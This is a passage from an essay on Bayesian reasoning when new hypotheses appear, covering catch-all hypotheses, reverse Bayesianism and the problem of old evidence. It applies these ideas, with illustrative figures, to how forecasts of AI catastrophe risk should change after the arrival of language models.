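They imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls, filled according to one of 26 theories named A to Z. On Theory A, every ball is labelled "A" except for a single "Z". Theories B to Y are similar, each with its own letter and one "Z". On Theory Z, every ball is labelled "Z". Coin flips decide which theory is true, giving Theory A a probability of about a half, Theory B a quarter, and so on down to about 1.5 in 100 million for Theory Z. Now someone draws a "Z". A person who had left Theory Z out of the calculation because it was so improbable would still give Theory A a probability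 of about a half. The correct probability for Theory A is now below one in a million, and Theory Z is almost certainly true.

Theory Z had a tiny probability, and leaving it out caused only a tiny error, in absolute terms, in the probability of drawing a "Z". But nearly all of that probability came from Theory Z, so omitting it made a "Z" look about 15 million times less probable than it was. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that it is safe to ignore improbable or unknown theories only if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if we can be sure that none of the ignored theories does. They suspect that neither condition has often held in the history of science.

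The food inspector's case meets neither condition. Suppose that before the tests she had kept 5 percent for a catch-all and divided the rest equally between a clean and a dirty kitchen. Suppose also that she thought the catch-all gave five positives only a 1 percent chance. (Both numbers are illustrative.) Then

P(K | five positives) = (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.475 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.475 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.77

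Even before she thinks of contaminated strips, she should be 77 percent confident that something other than a clean or dirty kitchen explains her results. She should give a dirty kitchen only a 23 percent chance, though it seemed almost certain when she assumed her list was complete.

This result depends heavily on a likelihood she has no good way to estimate. If the catch-all had given five positives a chance of one in 10,000, it would have ended up with about 3 percent instead. There is a limit to how far it can rise, though, since no likelihood is greater than 1. Write r for the size of the reserve and m for the average probability that the explicit hypotheses gave the evidence. Then

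P(K | E) ≤ r / (r + (1 − r)m)

In the text-prediction example, the two old hypotheses gave the news an average probability of 0.15. A reserve of 5 percent could therefore have risen to at most 26 percent, whatever hypotheses it contained. If the likelihoods had been 0.002 and 0.001 instead of 0.2 and 0.1, the limit would have been 97 percent. The odds between reinforcement learning and brain copying are the same in both cases, but the probability that both are wrong may be very different. A surprise can therefore be evidence that the list of hypotheses is incomplete, even if it doesn't change the relative odds of those already on it.

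A low likelihood alone means little. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, yet we shouldn't doubt the coin every time we toss it twenty times. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest looking for a new hypothesis when the evidence was improbable on every explicit hypothesis and other possible results would have fitted those hypotheses better. Five negative tests would have been a fairly ordinary result in either kitchen, but no sequence of tosses would have fitted a fair coin better than the one that came up, because all sequences are equally probable.

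### Awareness growth as finer discernment

Because of these difficulties, most philosophers who write about awareness growth exclude the catch-all or leave its probability undefined. De Canson argues that they have misjudged it. As she reconstructs their reasoning, nobody knows what the catch-all's content is, so nobody can tell how it bears on the evidence, and so there is no principled way to give it a probability.

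She replies that a person can know a lot about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Her main example is someone with a wrapped book who has heard of novels and poetry but never of short stories. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the owner has good reason to expect neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist impressed by how many past theories have failed may be similarly confident that today's will fail too, without knowing what will replace them. Some ordinary hypotheses are also harder to judge than a catch-all. For example, the book's owner may find it easier to say how likely "neither" is than how likely a novel is.

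De Canson also argues that the catch-all follows from standard probability theory and is not a special device that Bayesians add in case someone has a new idea later. The theory requires anyone who has a credence in a claim to have one in its denial. A person who considers whether it will rain also considers whether it won't. By the same rule, someone who considers "novel or poems" also considers "neither", unless those two exhaust the possibilities. On her view, nothing in the formal theory marks "neither" as a different kind of claim from "no rain".

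So new ideas always divide old ones. When the owner of the book learns about short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". When they learn that poems can be in prose or in verse, "poems" splits too. De Canson calls this the refinement view and describes awareness growth as an increase in discernment, in which the person comes to see differences among possibilities they had been treating as one.

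The refinement view fits the language-model path fairly well. To a reader of Bostrom, a text predictor was one more kind of oracle, so the idea divided a hypothesis they already had. For someone who had listed only reinforcement learning and brain copying, it divided "something else". The refinement view applies the same theory of rational belief to both people, which is an advantage because it would be odd if they needed different ones.

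De Canson's examples are more convincing about priors than about likelihoods. The pessimistic physicist can be 90 percent sure that today's theories are false and still have no idea how probable tomorrow's measurement is if they are false. Someone in 2018 could have been just as sure that every list of routes to AI was incomplete, without being able to say how probable a fluent chatbot was under "something else". De Canson can answer that ordinary hypotheses raise this problem too, and that tractability comes in degrees. She would be right, so an unclear likelihood is a poor reason to ban the catch-all. But it can leave a wide range of possible answers, as the inspector's 3 and 77 percent show. The refinement view implies that some of the probability of "something else" now belongs to text prediction, but not how much.

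Another objection concerns people who believe that their list is complete. Someone who thinks that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems has no "neither" option to divide when they learn of another kind. De Canson accepts that such people exist, but says they have made a logical mistake by taking a claim that could be false for one that must be true. Philosophers have long known that standard Bayesianism demands more logical insight than anyone has, so in her view awareness growth adds no new problem. This defends the theory, but it gives little help to someone who wrongly believes their list is complete. Romanovskiy, replying to Strevens's arguments for including the catch-all, points out that people often never formulate a "none of the above" option. Offering them a bet on it doesn't test what they believed before, because the offer brings the option to mind.

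### Car trouble and lists of AI scenarios

People tend to give too little probability to "none of the above" even when it is listed as an option. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported the classic experiments on this in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The one in the experiments showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

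Participants who saw the full tree assigned an average of 0.078 of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the amount the first group had assigned to them. For one pruned tree it should have risen to 0.468, but the mean estimate was 0.140. For another, which omitted the other three branches, it should have risen to 0.611, but the mean was 0.227. Participants gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. Dividing one branch into two made people think the problem was more common.

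The experiments show that the groups' answers are inconsistent with each other, but they don't show how often batteries really fail. The participants may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes, which is usually sensible when the diagram comes from an expert. This excuses the mechanics less, because they knew about the missing causes from their own work.

A list of AI scenarios resembles a pruned fault tree. Suppose a 2018 questionnaire had asked how general AI would arrive and had offered reinforcement learning, brain copying and "other". A low average probability for "other" would have been weak evidence that the experts had considered the alternatives and found them improbable, because a short list can produce a low average even when they haven't. Listing two kinds of reinforcement learning separately would probably have raised the total for reinforcement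 learning. Researchers could check for both effects by giving different versions of the list to randomly chosen groups, as Fischhoff and his colleagues did with reasons a car might not start. The problem is probably worse for AI than for cars. People who overlook a dead battery can remember it when someone mentions it, but nobody can mention a path that nobody has conceived, and there is no full tree to compare with the pruned one.

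A larger entry for "other" doesn't by itself make anyone more or less worried about AI. Take someone who thinks that catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 on the paths they can list, and who keeps 20 percent in reserve for paths they can't (both numbers are illustrative). Their overall probability of catastrophe is

P(C) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × P(C | K)

This could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.28, depending on how dangerous the unlisted paths are. To narrow the range, they need an opinion about the dangers of paths they have never imagined. They might base it on features that any route to powerful AI would share, such as competition between developers, or on how the dangers of earlier technologies compared with what people had expected.

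## When a new hypothesis appears, which old ones should lose probability?

The simplest way to make room for a new hypothesis is to reduce the probability of every old one by the same fraction. In the first example, the reasoner gave text prediction 5 percent by lowering reinforcement learning and brain copying from 50 percent each to 47.5, so the two remained equally likely.

### The ratio rule

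In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø turned this policy into a theory, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Write P for a person's credences before their awareness grows and P⁺ for their credences afterwards. If A and B are old hypotheses that cannot both be true, and neither had a credence of zero, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because the rule lowers the probabilities of the old hypotheses by a common factor when a new one is added, while conditionalization raises the probabilities of the surviving possibilities by a common factor. If the new hypothesis is incompatible with all the old ones and gets a credence of q, each old credence is multiplied by 1 − q. The rule doesn't determine q, and Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, stresses that many different sets of credences satisfy it.

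The case for the rule is that merely thinking of something new seems to be no reason to change one's mind about anything else. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, reject the rule in the end, but they explain its appeal by taking conditionalization apart. Someone who learns E becomes certain of E, and leaves every credence conditional on E as it was. A person who has a new idea has no E to become certain of, but they can still leave alone their credences conditional on the old list:

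P⁺(A | the truth is on the old list) = P(A)

This method restores the old probabilities if the new hypothesis is later ruled out, as it should. Suppose the reasoner learns that text prediction can't lead to general AI. Conditionalization then returns reinforcement learning and brain copying from 47.5 percent each to their original 50 percent. If the reasoner had taken the whole 5 percent from brain copying, they would finish at about 53 percent for reinforcement learning and 47 percent for brain copying, so considering a third hypothesis and dropping it would have changed their view of the other two.

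The philosopher Richard Bradley defends nearly the same rule in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø 2020) restates and extends their model, in which a possible state of the world specifies what every available action would lead to. With two actions and two consequences there are four states, and adding a third consequence makes nine. They assume that a person's preferences between bets on the old states stay the same when new states appear. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility theory, this implies that the probability ratios among the old states also stay the same.

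The 2020 paper extends the theory to discoveries that also rule out an old possibility. In its example, an injured athlete is considering a painkiller. Without it, he will be fit next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has a 50 percent chance of being able to compete next month. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he took it, he would need rehabilitation, so he could not compete next month, and he might never compete again. The discovery eliminates one of the two states he considered possible and adds a new one. Karni and colleagues therefore apply the ratio rule only to old states that survive the discovery. The athlete has only one such state, so the rule does not constrain his new probabilities.

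### Expansion and refinement

Writers on awareness growth distinguish expansion, in which a person thinks of a possibility incompatible with all the old ones, from refinement, in which they split an old possibility into finer ones. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) retells Bradley's weather example, which illustrates both. Someone expects tomorrow to bring cloud, rain, snow or sun, and either heat or cold. They give "rainy and cold" a credence of 0.4 and "snowy and cold" 0.1. Realizing that the day might be misty instead is an expansion. Both credences may fall to make room for mist, but "rainy and cold" must stay four times as probable as "snowy and cold".

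If the person realizes that the day might be humid or dry, that is a refinement. Each kind of weather on the list now has two versions, but the original list is as complete as before, so its credences must still sum to 1. If their ratios can't change either, the credences must stay the same. "Rainy and cold" keeps its 0.4, which the person now divides between a humid and a dry version. Bradley argues that finding your categories too coarse gives you no reason to change how likely you think each one is.

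So under the ratio rule, a person who regards a text predictor as a new kind of tool takes all its probability from tools, while a person who regards it as something quite new takes some from every hypothesis on the list. De Canson would say that even mist refines an old possibility, "something else", so its probability need not come from rain or snow.

### The singer and the coin

Mahtani objects to the rule with an example. A guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and gives a credence of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the guest also gives 0.5 to the claim that the singer is a tenant. The guest then realizes that there might be another tenant.

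Before the guest thought of another tenant, "landlord" and "tenant" had equal credences, so the rule requires them to stay equal. The guest still hasn't thought of visitors or recordings, so the two credences must add up to 1, and each stays at 0.5. But "landlord" and "Bob" also had equal credences, so "Bob" must stay at 0.5. Bob then has all of the tenants' probability, so under this rule the guest can never give the other tenant any credence.

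An obvious repair is to keep the ratio between the guest's credences in the landlord and in Bob, and to let the credence that a tenant is singing rise. If the guest ends up giving a third to each person, that credence goes from a half to two thirds. This seems reasonable because there may be more tenants than the guest had realised.

The same repair gives an absurd result in Mahtani's other example. Someone about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they give 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the coin landing with a lion showing. Then they learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If they give Stonehenge 0.2 and keep the ratio between heads and the lion, those two fall to 0.4 each. Tails then gets 0.6, even though they know the coin is fair. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and Stonehenge's probability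 should come only from the lion's.

The two cases have the same original credences, with landlord, Bob and tenant corresponding to heads, lion and tails. Yet the guest should keep the ratio between landlord and Bob, whereas the person with the coin should keep the ratio between heads and tails. No rule based only on the old credences and the logical relations among the hypotheses can give both answers. This also defeats Steele and Stefánsson's more careful version of the rule, which applies only when the new hypothesis doesn't favour either member of a pair. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so by their definition Stonehenge favours neither, and their rule wrongly preserves the ratio between heads and the lion.

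The two people had different reasons for their even odds. The coin is fair, so heads and tails are equally likely whatever the engravings. The guest was dividing credence equally among the possible singers, and had missed one.

Mahtani thinks people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, while an old friend who knows the cosy flat well would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their conscious credences can't explain the difference. On this view, what the guest should believe after thinking of a new possibility depends partly on attitudes the guest already had.

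She leaves aside radically new concepts. The language-model path mostly combined familiar parts, so her account could plausibly apply to it. Two writers who had never put those parts together might have reacted to GPT-3 quite differently, and their reactions would be some evidence of what they had implicitly believed. But reconstructing those beliefs years later is at least as hard as choosing a 2018 prior with hindsight.

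### A new idea can favour one old hypothesis over another

Steele and Stefánsson argue against the assumption that a new hypothesis leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late that evening, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less probable relative to a warm friendship, because a party would explain the visit without an affair.

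That is arguably an expansion, and one might hope the rule is safer for refinement. Their cinema example is meant to show that it isn't. A person is wondering whether tonight's film will be a thriller or a comedy. It will be in French or German, and the person, who speaks both badly, realises that the language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so they expect easy language. They also associate easy language with thrillers. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose they began with even odds between the genres, and now give easy language a probability of 0.8. They think the film would be a thriller with probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Then

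P⁺(thriller) = (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62

The person has only split their old possibilities, so under the ratio rule their credence in a thriller should have stayed at 0.5. But it would be odd to call their new credence irrational.

A defender can reply that this person was reasoning badly before, because they already knew the owner was simple-minded and should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person had most of what the inference required but lacked a connection that the new distinction supplied. Someone in 2018 could have been in the same position. Once they thought of text prediction, they might have noticed that a large network with enough data can sometimes do without a detailed theory of how minds work. That would be a reason to lower the probability of brain copying relative to reinforcement learning, which also relies on large networks.

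Another defence of the ratio rule splits the episode into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the distinction and keeps the ratios, then changes their mind about the genres. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that could justify the second. They also discuss a weaker principle about credences conditional on the old list. For refinements, it gives the same answers as the ratio rule, so the cinema example refutes it too. They leave open whether it holds for expansions.

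### Repairing the rule or doing without it

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process at a different point. Before people can keep a ratio, they have to decide which of their new hypotheses correspond to which old ones, a stage he calls awareness revision. They then assign credences, a stage he calls belief extension. He argues that a reformulated ratio rule still holds in Mahtani's cases if it takes its input from the first stage. For example, the person with the coin might recognise "lion" as a name they had been using for tails, carry over the odds between heads and tails, and then divide the probability of tails. The guest might recognise "tenant" as a name for Bob and carry over the odds between Bob and the landlord.

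Roussos leaves people some freedom in how they match the hypotheses, though he thinks they should disturb their earlier reasoning as little as possible. He seems right to treat the matching as the difficult part, but people have to do it before they can apply the rule. Two people who disagree about whether a text predictor is what they used to call a tool can both follow the rule and get different answers.

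Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, separates growing awareness from ordinary learning. His example is a patient waiting for a diagnosis. The patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then reports that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the test results exclude C2. The patient can't simply conditionalize, because they had no credence in C2. So they first extend their credences to the new distinction, perhaps giving each variant 1/8, and then remove C2 and rescale the rest by dividing by 7/8:

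P⁺(A) = (1/2) / (7/8) = 4/7
P⁺(B) = (1/4) / (7/8) = 2/7
P⁺(C1) = (1/8) / (7/8) = 1/7

A is still twice as probable as B, because the news didn't count against either. But A was twice as probable as C and is now four times as probable, because the news ruled out part of C. If the patient had divided C differently, A's probability could have ended up anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, allows any of these results, and reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which there is nothing to learn after the extension.

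The separation can affect decisions. If Karni and colleagues' athlete first realises that the drug might end his career, and only later that it can't get him back next month, he may still take it in between.

The separation is less clear when an idea is itself informative. In another of Piermont's examples, a card player thinks her opponent is probably irrational because his moves make no sense under the rules she knows. Then she discovers that the game has two variants. She learns nothing about the rules of either, but she now thinks it much more likely that he is playing sensibly by the rules of the other variant.

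Extended Bayesianism also barely constrains how people update on some discoveries. The patient's update has definite limits because two old hypotheses, A and B, lie entirely within what the doctor's news leaves possible. If every old hypothesis could instead be true with or without the news, the patient could extend their credences so that the news favours whichever hypothesis they like. The rule would only forbid them to revive something they had considered impossible. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts and regards the lack of guidance as correct, because the person's old beliefs have no connection to the discovery.

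Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, thinks that old credences often place no constraint on new ones. He imagines someone who knows nothing about a friend's politics and gives a credence of a third each to "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". They then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. He argues that it would be reasonable to give each of the four positions a quarter, since they would have done so if they had known of all four at the start. This raises the credence in "liberal" from a third to a half, which the ratio rule forbids for a refinement.

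Participants in the fault-tree experiments did something similar when they judged a problem more common because the diagram split its branch in two. For car failures this is clearly a mistake, because the diagram doesn't affect how often batteries die. Pettigrew's person has no frequencies to get wrong, only a policy of dividing credence equally, and the results of that policy depend on how the options are divided. His case shows that someone may reasonably drop the old ratios when they came from that policy. It is less convincing when the old credences were based on evidence.

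He also checks whether the standard arguments for conditionalization extend to new ideas. He finds that six arguments that agree about new evidence support three different norms for new awareness. Some place no constraint on it. These arguments depend on the expected results of a plan for updating, which people can't calculate for ideas they haven't had. Others require only that present credences be a weighted average of the credences the person might end up with. For example, someone evenly split on whether a friend is on the left or the right could move to 7/12 for the right on learning that there are two kinds of leftist, provided they would have moved equally far toward the left on learning that there are two kinds of rightist. The last two arguments require people to keep their old credences exactly, but only for refinements.

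Even that last pair assumes that people still trust their old credences, because it uses those credences to judge the new ones. Pettigrew argues that a new possibility often undermines this trust, usually because the person realises they would have set their credences differently if they had known of it from the beginning. The loss of trust tends to be local. Someone who learns of a new political position may rethink their credences about the friend's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left. He is describing when people abandon their credences, and he denies that there is a norm for when they should.

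So his view gives people more freedom than the others do. After learning about text prediction, a pessimist can keep their old credences and an optimist can discard theirs without either breaking a rule. They can still argue about whether a person who knew about text prediction in 2010 would have thought differently about agents. That question is about evidence, and some answers to it are better than others.

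Schipper shows that even a slight doubt about one's old credences can change the ratios between them. In a version of his example with round numbers, a person is 90 percent confident that even odds between two hypotheses are right, and 10 percent confident that the odds should be 2 to 1. They act on the view they trust most, so they use even odds. After a new distinction occurs to them, the even-odds view splits into ten versions, each held with 9 percent confidence, while the other view has only one version and keeps its 10 percent. That view is now the most trusted, so the person switches to 2 to 1, though their confidence in each view obeyed the ratio rule throughout. If the person averaged over all the views instead of acting on one, the odds would not change.

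### Do people keep the ratios?

In laboratory tests, people often keep the ratios. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that compared the relative probabilities participants gave to old events before and after they met events they had not foreseen. The experiments found no systematic departure from the ratio rule. Participants also didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way of foreseeing one, so few appear to have set aside probability for it.

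In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found that the ratios held when the new world still contained elements of the old one. But when a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a different one. This is close to what Pettigrew describes. The experiments can't show whether either response was right, and people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about whether language models belong to the old regime.

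### Agents, tools and text predictors

Suppose that someone in 2018 expects general AI to arrive either as agents or as tools. They give agents a credence of 0.6, with a 0.5 probability of catastrophe if agents come first. Tools get 0.4, with a 0.1 probability of catastrophe. These numbers, and all the others in this example, are illustrative. The overall probability of catastrophe is

P(C) = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.34

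Now the person thinks of text predictors and gives them a credence of 0.25 and a 0.1 probability of catastrophe. The table shows how the total probability of catastrophe depends on where the 0.25 comes from.

| How the person classes text predictors | Other agents | Other tools | Text predictors | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not thought of them | 0.60 | 0.40 | none | 0.34 |
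| Something new (expansion) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| A kind of tool (refinement) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| A kind of agent (refinement) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The person has learned nothing about the world yet, and the new hypothesis has the same probability and danger in every case. The total still falls by six points in one case, ten in another and not at all in the third. It falls most when the probability assigned to text predictors is taken from the most dangerous hypothesis on the list.

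The last row breaks the ratio rule. "Catastrophe" was one of the person's old hypotheses, so under a refinement it should have kept its 0.34. To obey the rule, they would have to raise the danger of all other agents from 0.5 to about 0.79 to offset the safer text predictors. Whether they should do so depends on what the 0.5 was a judgement about, as it did for the singer and the coin. If they were picturing game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning, they can keep the 0.5 and let the total fall to 0.24. If they had a general argument about anything that pursues goals, the 0.5 was meant to cover text predictors too, and they should ask why a text predictor would be so much safer than other agents.

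Then text predictors arrive first. When the person conditionalizes on this, the other hypotheses drop to zero and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 in all three cases. It no longer matters whether the 0.25 came from agents or tools, or whether it should have been 0.05. People who still disagree about how to classify a chatbot can agree on this estimate if they agree about how dangerous chatbots are.

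The ratio rule can at most set a limit on the remaining number, the probability of catastrophe given the new path. If text predictors are a kind of tool, and the person keeps their old figure of 0.1 for tools as a whole, then the probability of catastrophe given text predictors can't be higher than 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. But they chose that figure for tools while thinking of other tools. To do better, they have to study text predictors and what developers are likely to make from them, because the estimate has to cover everything that might follow, including agents built from text predictors.

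The source of the 0.25 can still affect the odds between worldviews, because a worldview usually allows several paths. Suppose the person is evenly split between a pessimistic worldview, which gives agents 0.9 and tools 0.1, and an optimistic one, which gives agents 0.3 and tools 0.7. These average to the original 0.6 and 0.4. If the probability of text predictors comes from tools, with the same fraction taken under both worldviews, their arrival favours optimism by 7 to 1, because the optimistic worldview gave tools seven times as much probability. If it comes from agents in the same way, their arrival favours pessimism by 3 to 1. If a quarter is taken from both agents and tools under each worldview, the odds don't change.

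How the person classed text predictors affects their estimate of risk if text predictors are more dangerous under one worldview than under the other. Say the probability of catastrophe is 0.3 under the pessimistic worldview and 0.05 under the optimistic one. After text predictors arrive, the person's overall probability of catastrophe is about 0.08 if they classed text predictors as tools, 0.24 if as agents, and 0.18 if as something new. Extended Bayesianism permits all three answers, because either worldview could be true whether or not text predictors came first. To choose between them, the person needs some independent reason to think that text predictors were more probable under one worldview than under the other.

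## Can language models support a theory that was devised to explain them?

A theory of what language models are might supply such a reason. If an assistant is in effect a human-like character, what we know about people is some guide to what it will do, but that guide may fail if the assistant is something stranger that can pass for a person. However, the best-known theories of both kinds came after GPT-3 and were meant to explain behaviour that people had already seen. On the standard Bayesian account, that behaviour can't make the theories any more probable.

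### Mercury's orbit

Clark Glymour pointed out this problem in 1980, alongside the problem of new theories. His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts over time, and Newtonian mechanics could not fully explain the shift. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for half a century when Einstein found, in 1915, that general relativity implied it. According to *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Strevens, 2012), physicists then and now have counted this among the strongest evidence for the theory.

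Bayes' rule gives a different answer. By 1915 physicists were certain of the shift, E, so their credence in it was 1. Supposing that a theory T is true doesn't make a certain fact any less certain, so the likelihood was 1 too:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

Old evidence, meaning evidence already known when someone formulated a theory, is common. Strevens notes that Darwin knew about his finches before he became an evolutionist, and that economists already knew how the business cycle behaved when they devised their theories of it. He adds that Bayesianism doesn't exactly give a wrong answer about old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian starts with every theory and never has to ask whether old evidence supports a new one.

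Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* distinguishes two questions. One is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for relativity, long after everyone has taken it into account. The other is how the orbit raised Einstein's confidence in the theory in 1915.

### Imagining away the evidence

An obvious reply is to ask how confident people would have been in E if they had not known it. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defend this approach. The food inspector did something similar when she gave the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated the prior it should have had before her tests.

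The method works well if the hypotheses are precise and the evidence is isolated. In an example from *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* (Pregel, 2023), someone rolls a die several times and then asks how probable that sequence of numbers was if the die was fair, and how probable it was if the die was loaded. They can calculate both probabilities even though they have seen the rolls.

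Mercury is harder, because much else depends on what people know about its orbit. For example, the anomaly may have led scientists to run further experiments whose results they would otherwise lack. Pregel points out that the beliefs of 1859, when Urbain Le Verrier identified the anomaly, are the wrong ones to use, since Einstein knew far more physics than anyone did then. The alternative is to invent a history of physics from 1859 to 1915 in which nobody noticed the anomaly, which Pregel thinks is practically impossible.

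Language models are more like the Mercury case than the die case. To imagine not knowing that a text predictor can hold a conversation, a person today would have to forget years of research and products, and probably most of what they think about how hard language is.

Garber is willing to assume that some version of the method explains why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence. But he denies that it explains the actual rise in Einstein's confidence. A calculation about what would have happened if Einstein hadn't known about Mercury's orbit doesn't describe that change.

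### Counting the explanation as news

Garber answers that Einstein did learn something new in 1915. He already knew about the orbit, but he learned that his theory implied it. This answer builds on a suggestion that Glymour made and rejected.

Standard Bayesianism cannot represent this discovery either, because it requires people to be certain of every consequence of every theory they consider. Garber calls this requirement absurd, because not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He therefore lets people be unsure whether T implies E, and proves that for some coherent credences, learning that it does raises the probability of T even though E is already certain.

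The proof shows that such credences exist, but not when anyone ought to have them. Richard Jeffrey proposed conditions under which the increase must happen. Oddly, if someone thinks a theory is as likely to imply E as to imply not-E, these conditions can hold only if the theory's prior probability was at most one half. Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, asks why old evidence shouldn't be able to confirm a theory that was already probable.

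Sprenger combines the two approaches. Let R be the claim that T implies E, and imagine a scientist who doesn't yet know E. His first condition is that E is certain if T and R are both true. He also requires that R has no bearing on E if T is false. If a friend has cancelled a ski trip, hearing that he would have bought a jacket for it tells you nothing about whether he will buy one now. Finally, E must not be too probable if T is true but doesn't imply it. From these conditions Sprenger proves that

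P(T | E and R) > P(T | E)

Suppose, for illustration, that the scientist gives T a prior of 0.1 and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it implies E, whether or not T is true. Suppose also that E has a probability of 0.1 unless T is true and implies it. Learning E alone then raises the probability of T to about 24 percent, and learning R as well raises it to about 53 percent.

Pregel's main objection is that Einstein, unlike this scientist, was fully aware of Mercury's orbit when he made his discovery. The objection still applies if nobody is ever completely certain of an observation. Pregel calculates, under some simplifying assumptions, that if the scientist is already 99 percent sure of E, learning R can raise the probability of T by only about one percentage point, which is far too little for one of relativity's best pieces of evidence.

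A theory of language models also faces a problem that relativity didn't, because it rarely implies any particular behaviour and at best makes the behaviour unsurprising. Sprenger extends his proof to explanations that leave some doubt about E, and Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, similarly relax Garber's assumptions. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that both solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated for explanations of this kind.

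In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) hold instead that a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they already know. This view usefully directs attention to the rival explanations, which are usually what people disagree about.

None of this helps an author who designed a theory to explain E, because the author knew from the start that it would. Garber and Sprenger both accept that the author learns nothing from the fit. Strevens thinks this misses something important, since Darwin wanted to explain the origin of species and his theory surely deserves credit for doing so. Garber replies that the probability the author first gave the theory already takes the evidence into account. This seems right, and it means that someone who finds a theory plausible because it explains chatbots so well, and then cites chatbots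 as evidence for it, has counted the same evidence twice.

### What a flexible theory should pay

Philosophers call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit the data, and prediction when someone builds it without using the data. Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that some earlier writers instead distinguished the two by whether the data or the theory came first. Mercury's orbit shows why that order is a poor guide. Astronomers already knew the orbit, but Einstein hadn't adjusted his theory to fit it, so it tested the theory much as a new observation would have.

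The danger in accommodation is overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the data along with the real pattern. A wiggly enough curve can pass through any five points on a graph and still land far from the sixth. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist fails to guard against overfitting. If they are right, a theory fitted to old data may be respectable, but its author needs to show that it could not have fitted almost any data.

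Bayes' rule builds in part of this protection if people apply it to the whole theory. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A rigid theory says the third will happen. A flexible theory has a dial with ten settings, all equally probable, and each setting predicts a different outcome. The two theories start out equally credible, and the third outcome happens. The rigid theory gave it a probability of 1. The flexible theory gave it

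P(E | flexible) = (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.1

The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the rigid theory. The flexible theory has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent, although its third setting has risen from 5 percent to 9 percent. Strevens makes the same distinction for cases where a theory could have fitted any result. In those cases, the result makes the chosen setting more probable but not the theory itself.

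It would be a mistake to present the third setting as a theory in its own right, with a prior of 50 percent. The third setting would then tie with the rigid theory, because both gave the outcome a probability of 1. It should get only a tenth of that prior, because there were nine other settings. The settings on a dial are easy to count, but a theory stated in words may have hundreds of possible readings that nobody listed.

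So it matters whether someone made a prediction before seeing the result. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who already has her data and then announces that she predicts those same data. Most people would call this dishonest, which suggests they think a theory gains more support from predicting data than from being fitted to them afterwards. Dellsén argues that fitting a theory to the data afterwards has its own advantage, because nobody had a reason to bend the data towards that theory.

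### Two accounts of a text predictor

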